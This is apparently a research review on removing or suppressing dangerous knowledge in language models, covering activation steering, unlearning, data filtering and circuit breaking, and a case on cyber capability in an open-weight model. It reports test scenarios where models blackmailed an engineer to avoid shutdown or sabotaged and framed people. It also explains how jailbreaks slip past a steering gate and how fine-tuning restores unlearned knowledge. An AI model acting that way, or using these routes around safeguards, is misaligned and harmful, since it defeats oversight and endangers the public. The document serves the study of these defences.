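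The gate is the weak point, because a prompt that doesn't open it reaches the unmodified model. It opened for 86 percent of plainly worded questions about the forgotten authors, 74 percent of those wrapped in seven kinds of jailbreak, and only 1 percent of unrelated prompts. Missing this many questions may be tolerable when the information is a novelist's date of birth. But an attacker seeking dangerous biology could try many wordings, and would need far fewer than one in four to get past the gate. The developer could lower the threshold, but would then steer more harmless questions.

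Anyone who holds the weights can switch activation steering off. The GUARD-IT paper therefore recommends it for models that a company runs on its own computers. The paper adds that the company must protect the stored vectors too, because they come from the material the model is supposed to forget.

### Steering by further training

Developers mostly shape behaviour through fine-tuning, hoping it generalises to situations the training didn't include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines when it does.

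The work responded to earlier tests in which Anthropic gave models a goal and put them in fictional dilemmas where misbehaving would help them achieve it. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's training left a gap, because its safety examples were almost all conversations, while the tests required the model to act on its own with software tools. They suggest that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in fiction often do. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

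They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
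| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In every example in the second row, the AI turned down the chance to misbehave, yet the model trained on them learned surprisingly little. To get the better answers in the third row, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as to operate openly and within established rules, then deleted those instructions before training. The new answers explained why the bad option was wrong.

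In the last row's examples, a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so they look much less like the test. They still worked as well as 28 times as much text that resembled it. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal here too. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. None of the stories was about blackmail, but the best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later training with rewards. This complicates the claim that data selection can't affect tendencies, because adding good examples can help even if filtering out bad ones does little.

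Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that short training runs can reduce several unwanted tendencies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each training run took about half an hour on one chip. The best methods largely preserved general ability, and they also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the agents could measure their progress because all ten failures already had public tests, and a developer can't measure progress on a fault that nobody has noticed.

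### How far trained behaviour carries over

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. Anthropic had used such training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which the company used the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues consider narrow training risky because it can stop the test from revealing misbehaviour that remains in other situations.

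Their successes have limits too. The model's answers differed depending on whether the question was "what does Claude think" or "what do you think", so it had not fully adopted the character they were trying to teach. They don't know exactly why the stories worked, and they stress that a score of zero on the current tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. The experiments also concern an AI that misbehaves without being asked, so they provide little evidence about a determined user who wants help with a weapon.

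Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who studies the internal mechanisms of models at the same company, Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a few well-designed datasets can change behaviour across many contexts while most don't. But developers can't yet tell in advance whether a new dataset will do so.

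OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Spec, as Constantin reports. Anthropic writes in the preface to its constitution that Claude might not always live up to the document, and promises to report where Claude falls short.

Finding such lapses may be getting harder. Developers often check a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning out. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's activations. Steering vectors could help with this even where they control behaviour poorly, because in *AxBench* difference of means was much better at detecting a concept than at producing one.

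## Does retraining bring the capability back?

Retraining matters for data curation, capability removal and unlearning, which all shape the model's weights. It isn't needed to undo activation steering, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it. There is strong evidence that fine-tuning quickly reverses most unlearning. Researchers disagree about whether better methods could change this or whether developers have to act during pretraining to get a lasting effect.

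### Two models with the same answers

Many unlearning methods train a model to answer as if it had never learned the forget domain. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) tested what happens when such training succeeds almost perfectly.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, the domain to be forgotten. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. Then they trained two students to match the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. By the end, each student's probabilities nearly matched the oracle's.

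Finally, they fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and judging each model by its fastest recovery. The student that began with the bilingual weights regained Korean quickly, while the one that began with random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same when the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

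Since the students gave nearly identical answers, the difference must come from what the first student inherited in its weights. Its training had suppressed Korean without removing it. A real developer could hardly do better by training on outputs alone, because making an oracle requires the pretraining run that unlearning is meant to avoid.

The experiment is unrealistic in one respect. Half of the bilingual model's training text was Korean, but dangerous knowledge makes up a small share of real training data. Knowledge that appears less often in training might be easier to remove.

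### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

The student model's slow relearning suggested a way to make unlearning last. A developer could unlearn the forget domain in one model, then distil that model into a new one that starts from random weights. The new model learns only from the old model's outputs, so it should not inherit knowledge that those outputs no longer show.

Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods and copied each unlearned model into a new one. The first method was RMU, and the second combined gradient ascent on forget text with ordinary training on retain text. The third, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads forget text. In every case the new model relearned the forget domain more slowly than the unlearned model it was copied from, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

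The result depended on how well the original unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic test, the model unlearned with RMU had 62 percent accuracy on the operations it was meant to keep and 6.8 percent on those it was meant to lose. The model unlearned with MaxEnt had 80 percent and 1.3 percent. The copy of the RMU model was less resistant to retraining than the copy of the MaxEnt model.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them:

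$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. The weights don't change when $\alpha = 0$, and the model starts again from random weights when $\alpha = \beta = 1$. The developer then repairs the damaged model by training it to match the undamaged one. More damage makes the forget domain harder to relearn, but also makes the repair take longer.

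At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 percent of the computation. Most of the saving is in labelling, because UNDO required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it. A company that already distils its large models into smaller ones to reduce running costs could unlearn before distilling at little extra expense.

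### Is cheap, lasting unlearning possible?

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee writes that existing methods for robust, low-compute unlearning don't work, and adds, "I suspect that no method will".

Lee reasons that training produces whatever weights help with prediction, and that the same weights support many abilities. Removing one ability therefore means rebuilding much of what the network has learned, which takes more compute the more there is to rebuild. A method that uses little compute leaves most of the weights nearly unchanged, so fine-tuning only has to reconnect the suppressed behaviour to knowledge that is still there.

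Lee presents this as a personal view and admits there is no formal argument that it must be true. It might not apply to a future network whose parts are sparse and fully understood. Lee also accepts that suppression may be enough against weak attackers, and that damaging the weights doesn't guarantee removal. The developer still has to restore the useful abilities and run relearning tests.

The experiments support only part of the claim. They show that matching a model's outputs is not enough, but they don't rule out methods that choose more carefully which internal changes to make. UNDO's full protection still took most of a pretraining run, which fits Lee's view, but a better method might need less. The best way to test the prediction is to look at unlearning methods designed to withstand retraining.

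### Methods designed to resist relearning

Ordinary unlearning does poorly on the split test, in which researchers fine-tune a model on some of the forgotten facts and then test it on the others. Xiao and colleagues cite recovery rates above 88 percent from Deeb and Roger's experiments. They also found high recovery in their own tests on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, where fine-tuning after RMU restored 90 percent of the accuracy the model had lost on cybersecurity questions, 62 percent on biology questions and 88 percent on the dates of historical events.

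They explain this by examining how activations vary from one piece of forget text to another. Most of the variation lies along a few dominant directions that many texts share. The rest lies along a large number of minor directions. Unlearning mainly changes activations along the dominant directions, and fine-tuning on related text easily changes them back, often by more than 90 percent. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that $T$ steps of fine-tuning reverse along direction $k$ is

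$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose the variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and $cT$ is 0.05. Fine-tuning then reverses 99 percent of the change along the first direction but only 5 percent along the second.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss, which pushes training to act on the minor ones. MCU was combined with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking trains the hidden units in each layer to produce outputs at right angles to their original outputs on forget text. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

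The table gives accuracy on forgotten facts before and after the fine-tuning step of the split test. Guessing would score about 25 percent. The last column gives the range of general-knowledge scores across the three tests.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 45.5–56.8 |
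| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 | 58.7–61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 | 64.6–65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 | 63.8–64.7 |

With all three techniques combined, few of the facts came back and general knowledge barely declined. CIR accounted for most of the improvement on the hazardous subjects. It cut the cybersecurity score after fine-tuning by 18.6 points, and adding MCU cut it by a further 5.6. Without CIR, adding MCU to RMU lowered the score by less than one point.

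The score after fine-tuning also depends on the method's settings. The biology score was 36.7 percent when the researchers subtracted only two dominant directions and 24.3 percent when they subtracted four. A developer could use the split test to find a good setting, but would then need a different test to check the result fairly.

These results count against Lee's prediction, because the method takes little compute and most of the facts stayed hidden or gone. But the split test and Lee's experiment measure different things. An attacker who wants virology knowledge can fine-tune on papers that contain the missing facts. Lee claims that an unlearned model would learn from those papers faster than a model that never knew the subject, and the split test can't show whether it would. A model must therefore resist the split test for its knowledge to count as removed, but resisting it doesn't prove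 removal.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, keep the usual unlearning losses but change how training updates the weights. Standard training software scales the update to each weight separately. Their method treats each matrix of weights as a unit. It breaks the gradient $G$ down into separate patterns of change, then gives every pattern the same strength:

$$G = U\Sigma V^\top \qquad\qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$$

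The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the strengths of the patterns, $W$ is the weight matrix and $\eta$ is the step size. If a gradient consists of two patterns with strengths 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent changes the weights 100 times as much along the first as along the second, while the spectral update changes them equally along both. The spectral update may work for a similar reason to MCU, since both methods shift some of the change away from the strongest directions.

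In the relearning test, models first unlearned 10 percent of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a random tenth of the forgotten material and measured the shortest prompt from which a model could complete an answer word for word. With each of three unlearning losses, the spectral version recovered less than the standard one. When combined with negative preference optimisation, the spectral version stayed close to a model that had never seen those authors.

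This is weaker evidence than the split test. It concerns exact recall of material the models learned in a brief fine-tuning run, and some of the recovery may be new learning from the fine-tuning text. It does suggest that the way a developer applies an unlearning loss can affect how long the result lasts.

### How the levers compare

Several studies have run the same relearning test on unlearning and on methods that act during pretraining. Unlearning did worse in each of them.

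Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. The model treated with RMU matched the untreated model's loss on biology after 13 million biology tokens. The model treated with Selective Gradient Masking, their form of localised removal, needed 92 million, as did the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million.

The untreated model had trained on roughly 137 million tokens of biology. When relearning, the filtered and masked models needed about two thirds as much, and the model treated with RMU needed about a tenth as much. The masked model was also slightly worse at general subjects, which could have slowed its relearning. To check this, the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss. Late in fine-tuning, its progress was about the same as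 the weakly filtered model's. Masking therefore seems about as durable as filtering, but these results don't show that it is more durable.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned models on medical papers. At 1.8 billion weights, the model treated with RMU needed the fewest tokens to reach parity. The model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many, the one trained with loss masking 3 times as many, and the one trained with token replacement 13 times as many. Loss masking may have done so much worse than token replacement because it leaves medical words in the text the model reads. Larger models recovered with a smaller share of their original training compute under every treatment, but that share fell most steeply for RMU. If that continues, unlearning will fall further behind filtering as models grow.

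In the largest test, the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models still scored below the unfiltered model after retraining on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to retraining as the best methods applied after training. They compared it with circuit breaking, which trains small adapters to scramble a model's activations on harmful text.

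Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, so circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

Roland and colleagues tested models with 800 million weights. MaxEnt initially made them much worse at virology, cybersecurity and two other subjects, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the loss. GRAM, which keeps each subject in a removable module, resisted the same fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The researchers expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

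### DETER: suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make medicine slower to relearn than it is after filtering alone. They used DETER, which adds regular gradient ascent steps to pretraining on filtered data.

They ranked educational web pages by medical content, removed the top fifth of the text, measured in tokens, and trained the model on the rest. Each suppression step raised the model's loss on the most medical part of what they had removed, the top 5 percent of the original collection:

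$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_{\text{medical}};\, \theta)$$

In this simplified form of the update, $\ell$ is the next-token loss, $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The extra steps increase the total number of steps by about 2 percent.

The study trained models of four sizes and measured tokens to parity on medical research papers from PubMed. At 1.03 billion weights, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel. The DETER model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

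DETER's advantage grew with model size. Across the four models, from the smallest (113 million weights) to the largest, the number of tokens was 0.39, 0.47, 1.58 and 2.09 million. With filtering alone, it stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 million. Applying RMU to the filtered models, with as much medical text as DETER had used, raised the number only to 0.15 million at the largest size.

Before fine-tuning, the largest RMU model was worse at medical questions than the DETER model, but it recovered with about a fourteenth as many tokens. A treated model's initial performance is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the treatment.

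The way the optimiser is set up can also make damage to a capability look more lasting than it is. An optimiser keeps running averages of recent gradients and uses them to set the size of each update. DETER keeps one set of averages for ordinary training and another for suppression. When the two shared a single set, medical knowledge appeared far more damaged, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing also raised the smallest model's loss on biology by 25.6, compared with 0.57 for separate sets.

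Gradient ascent worked better than six other, more elaborate losses in tests at the smallest size. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary pretraining reinforces the useful predictions while gradient ascent suppresses the medical ones. After pretraining, nothing reinforces the useful predictions during gradient ascent unless the developer adds a retain loss.

Starting suppression later made relearning harder still. A 521-million-weight model that began suppression 60 percent of the way through pretraining needed 16.0 times as many tokens to relearn as a model trained with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for one that began suppression at the start. But the late start did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Early in training, a model may not yet represent medicine separately from neighbouring subjects, and larger models may begin to do so sooner.

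Medicine is harder to teach to a DETER model than to a model trained on filtered text. One explanation is that the DETER model knew less medicine to begin with, because the filtered model still picked up some from the web pages that remained. Another is that DETER arranged the model's weights in a way that obstructs learning medicine. A different kind of fine-tuning might get around an obstruction, but it could not restore knowledge that the model never had. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

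The evidence is also limited because the researchers pretrained each model once and tested only medicine. Every model reached parity, and DETER did so after 2.09 million tokens, equivalent to only 0.010 percent of its pretraining data. When fine-tuning continued well past that point, the largest DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered model, but by the end it did no worse than a model trained with token filtering.

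### Why the token counts differ so much

The table collects the main results. For the first three studies, higher numbers mean that the capability took longer to return.

| Study | Model and forget domain | Measure | Unlearning and similar methods | Filtering | Other methods during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion weights, medicine | Tokens to parity | RMU on the filtered model: 0.15 million | Documents: 0.10 million; tokens: 0.23 million | DETER: 2.09 million |
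| Shilov and colleagues | 0.25 billion, biology | Tokens to parity | RMU: 13 million | Weak: 85 million; strict: 92 million | Selective Gradient Masking: 92 million |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion, medicine | Tokens to parity, with RMU as 1 | RMU: 1 | Documents: 1.5; loss masking: 3; replacement: 13 | Not tested |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion, biological threats | Scores after up to 305 million tokens | Circuit breaking: far less resistant | Still below the unfiltered model | Not tested |
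| Roland and colleagues | 0.8 billion, four dual-use subjects | Loss after about 0.5 million tokens | MaxEnt: mostly reversed | Resistant | GRAM: close to filtering |

Filtering looks hundreds of times more durable in some studies than in others, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. The 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* study and the half a million in the GRAM study are both fixed amounts of retraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, reaching parity would take more than the 305 million tokens tested.

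Parity is also harder to reach in some studies than in others. The untreated Wikipedia model had trained on biology articles like those in the test, so a treated model had to make up for all of that training. In the DETER study, the untreated model had trained on educational web pages, but the test used research papers. Fine-tuning on research papers teaches a model their style as well as their medical content. A filtered model could therefore reach parity partly by learning the style, which probably helps to explain why 0.10 million tokens were enough.

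Filtering methods also differ in how well they resist retraining. Rathi and Radford found that token replacement was nearly nine times as resistant as document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi found that it was about twice as resistant. Both studies removed medical content from the same collection of web pages, but they used models of different sizes and set their filters differently.

The results for RMU depend on the model it is applied to. Rathi and Radford found RMU less durable than document filtering, while in Glarou and Jaggi's DETER study the RMU model lasted 1.5 times as long as the filtered one. These findings are compatible because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to an already filtered model, so their figure measures the extra benefit of unlearning, which was small.

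For these reasons, only comparisons within a study are reliable. In these comparisons, keeping knowledge out of the weights, or confining it to weights that the developer deletes, consistently works better than unlearning it afterwards. But none of them included MCU or CIR, so it is unclear how much these newer methods would narrow the gap.

Lack of computing power would not stop an attacker from undoing even the most durable treatments. The largest retraining test of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text, since assembling dangerous material takes expertise and money, though nobody has measured how much. The obstacle is much smaller when the data is public. For example, anyone can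 download viral protein sequences, so a filtered protein model is cheap to restore.

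## Can a dangerous capability be separated from general ability?

Someone with the right documents may not need to retrain a filtered model, because they can paste the documents into the prompt. A model might also infer the missing facts, or learn a dangerous skill from training on harmless tasks. In each case, the general ability that makes the model useful would undo the removal. This is the main reason critics call removal futile. So far, the evidence supports them more for skills than for facts.

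### Supplying the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues gave their *Deep Ignorance* models an open-book test, in which the prompt includes the abstract that answers the question. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had removed documents about biological threats, but the models had learned to read scientific prose from the remaining documents.

The test is easy, because a model could pass by finding the right sentence in its prompt. Someone trying to misuse the model would need more, such as help adapting a published method or working out why an experiment failed. A filtered model might be poor at this even with the paper in its prompt, because papers leave out much of what specialists know. The result shows that a filtered model can still read about a subject, but not how well it can apply what it reads.

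Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues had described the general problem a year earlier in *UnUnlearning* (2024). They argue that even exact unlearning can't stop a user from putting the forgotten knowledge back into the prompt, after which the model can behave as if it had never lost it. They conclude that developers will still need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, but the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce such filters.

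### What circuit breaking added

O'Brien and colleagues tried to close this gap with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Let $a_0(x)$ be the original model's activations on text $x$ at some layer, and $a_\theta(x)$ those of the model in training. The usual forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{a_\theta(x)\cdot a_0(x)}{\|a_\theta(x)\|\,\|a_0(x)\|}\right)$$

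This loss is the cosine of the angle between the new activations and the old ones, with negative values set to 0. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles or further apart. Suppose a sentence about a pathogen originally produces the activations (3, 4). If training turns them to (4, −3), then $4 \times 3 - 3 \times 4 = 0$ and the loss is zero. The later layers still receive activations of the usual size, but in a direction unrelated to the sentence's original meaning. The retain loss works as in RMU.

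The researchers trained adapters to do this at six layers spread through the network. In a second version, they added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations in ways that tend to bring out unwanted answers, to teach the model to withstand such disturbances.

When either version of circuit breaking was added, the filtered models resisted answering the biology questions even with the abstract in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts from the weights, while circuit breaking interfered with how the model processed text on the subject, including text that a user supplied.

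Combining filtering with circuit breaking also helped against other attacks. When the prompt included solved questions, filtered models answered more of the biology questions correctly than circuit-broken ones, so filtering gave weaker protection. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models fixed this and also made them more resistant to attacks that alter activations directly. Those attacks had been surprisingly effective against filtered models on multiple-choice questions, though not on questions without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks brought out general tricks for choosing between options rather than hidden knowledge of biology.

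This protection can also make a filtered model less useful to trusted users. Giving them a restricted database only works if the model can understand what it retrieves, and a virologist would have little use for a model that can't process a virology paper. Circuit breaking works through adapters, so the company could run the model without the adapters for the virologist, as long as it kept control of the weights.

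### Where the combination failed

None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an open-book prompt. The results for each defence alone make the reason fairly clear. Fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking, even with harmless training text. The filtered model can then use text about the subject again, so the prompt can supply what it doesn't know. Filtering still slows relearning, but the attacker no longer needs the model to relearn much.

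Circuit breaking was the only safeguard that worked against supplied knowledge, but it was also the one that fine-tuning could remove. The combination is therefore more useful to a company that keeps its weights private and controls fine-tuning than to the developer of an open-weight model, even though the open-weight developer needs it more.

By autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, one of the study's two lead authors, had come to think that filtering alone was insufficient for open-weight models and that the paper had presented it too favourably. The paper had argued that a model adds little for someone who could look up the same documents, but this assumed the chatbots of mid-2025. Since then, AI agents have become able to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they can help even people who could do the work without them. O'Brien can already program, yet gets a great deal of help from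 agents that run experiments around the clock.

This correction is convincing because reading papers is only the start of a technical project. Somebody also has to plan the work, notice contradictions, and find out what went wrong. An agent that does these things well is useful to someone who already has the papers, so a filtered model can become more dangerous as its general ability improves, even if it never learns another fact about viruses.

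Aggressive filtering may help for a time, and O'Brien hasn't concluded that filtering fails at its original purpose of keeping a model from learning a subject. But O'Brien thinks a robust solution would also have to stop an open-weight model from learning the subject later and from reasoning about it in context. He thinks this needs new science, not larger versions of known techniques. Such a solution would also make it harder to separate the dangerous capability from general ability, because a model that can't reason about any text on dangerous biology will probably be a poor assistant for much of ordinary biology.

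### Working out what was deleted

A stronger version of the argument that removing knowledge is futile holds that the model could reconstruct it without anyone supplying it. A model that knows chemistry and reasons well might rederive a deleted procedure, just as a mathematician who has forgotten a theorem might prove it again from the axioms.

Whether a dangerous capability can be separated from general ability depends on whether the deleted knowledge can be inferred from what is left. Many facts can't be, including many effects of viral mutations, which scientists could discover only by experiment. A model without those experimental results could narrow down the possibilities but would often have to guess among the rest.

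Guessing can still work if the model can check its guesses. Suppose a task depends on $k$ unknown details, each with $n$ plausible values. The greatest number of attempts needed is

$$n^k \;\text{ if only the whole can be tested} \qquad\qquad nk \;\text{ if each detail can be tested separately}$$

With five details and ten values each, the first case takes 100,000 attempts and the second takes 50. The time each attempt takes matters just as much. At one minute each, 50 attempts take less than an hour, but at one week each they take almost a year.

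A model can rediscover deleted knowledge more easily in software, because an agent can run a program thousands of times and error messages often show which part failed. Laboratory work is usually harder to learn this way, because experiments are slow, need materials and skilled people, and may fail for no clear reason. This supports Fabien Roger's view that a model would find virology harder to rediscover than software vulnerabilities, and it suggests that deleting knowledge gives more lasting protection in biology. That advantage would shrink if models became much better at simulating experiments.

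There is little direct evidence on whether a model can reconstruct dangerous knowledge from general knowledge. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models still knew general biology, but they scored near chance on questions about biological threats when they saw no answer options. That counts against the idea that a model that knows general biology will automatically recover what filtering removed. But these models were small, and the test gave them no opportunity to reason. A stronger model given room to reason at length might do much better.

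A fair test would take a highly capable model that had never seen the forget domain, give it plenty of time to reason and no documents, and compare it with an equally capable unfiltered model. It would also need to score facts that follow from general science separately from those that only an experiment could reveal, because averaging the two could make reconstruction look easier or harder than it is for the facts that matter.

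### Do skills filter as well as facts?

Most research on filtering measures knowledge, using exam questions or loss on text. Skills are harder to isolate than knowledge. Finding a security flaw in a program involves reading code, understanding what the computer will do with unusual input, and testing ideas until one works. Programmers do the same things when they fix ordinary bugs, so a developer can delete every document about hacking from the training data and still train a model extensively in most of what a hacker does.

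In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI provided an informative case with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with almost 3 trillion weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from its reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept general coding tasks.

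Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the company scaled up later stages of training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this to security-related content in its general mid-training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning problems. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That is a generous reading, since the training included security tasks, though Moonshot may have meant them to teach defence.

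To measure the effect of removing this data, Moonshot used its own test of exploit development, which covers recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeds if it can make the program run code of its choosing, with the usual protections switched on, within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of four models:

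| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points. Since K3.1 Pro would otherwise have improved on K3 by 57.2 points, it eliminated about a sixth of the improvement:

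$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17$$

Even this may overstate what the measurement shows. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If there were 21, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differed by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. If there were more, the difference would be more reliable but still modest.

### Why the effect was small

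One explanation is that exploit development is mostly general programming and reasoning. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro with much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of domains. If Moonshot removed nearly all the security data, general training must account for most of the jump from 33.3 to 81 percent. That would be strong evidence that developers can't filter out a skill the way they filter out facts.

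But the removal may also have come too late or missed too much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, so Moonshot apparently didn't pretrain it from scratch. Whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining was probably still in the weights, and later training could build on it. The *Deep Ignorance* models, by contrast, were never trained on the text that their filters removed. Moonshot's filter might also have left much security material in the later data, and nobody outside the company can tell how much without the filter's error rate.

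These explanations suggest different remedies. If the filter missed material or came too late, a developer could filter more carefully and start earlier. If the skill comes from general programming, better filtering would achieve little unless the developer also accepted a model that was worse at programming. To distinguish the two explanations, a developer could pretrain one model without any security text, give it the same later training as an unfiltered model, and compare them. This would be very expensive for a model the size of K3.1 Pro.

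K3.1 Pro did remain strong at general coding after the removal. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Constantin and Maier give no coding score for the version trained without the removal, so the removal may have caused a small loss. Moonshot kept the model very capable at programming but made it only slightly worse at hacking, well short of eliminating that ability.

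A narrower capability might be easier to separate. Someone defending a program often needs only to find and fix a flaw, whereas an attacker has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, which can take several more steps that all have to succeed. A developer could try to keep a model's ability to find and fix flaws while limiting its ability to build exploits. The separation would still be imperfect, because security professionals also build exploits to confirm that a flaw is serious.

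Moonshot's stated aim was also more limited than removal. The company said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old code that nobody else reviews. Whether a release meets this standard depends on what other models can do. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro scored above DeepSeek's open model before the removal and just below it afterward, but the released model still solved four fifths of the tasks.

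### What a government test found

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from three cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

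*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results. The testers disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 and ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot provides it to customers.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded; reached step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 succeeded; reached step 19 on average |
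| Harder version, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 succeeded | None succeeded; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Secured network with no known way in | None of 12 succeeded | None of 12 succeeded |

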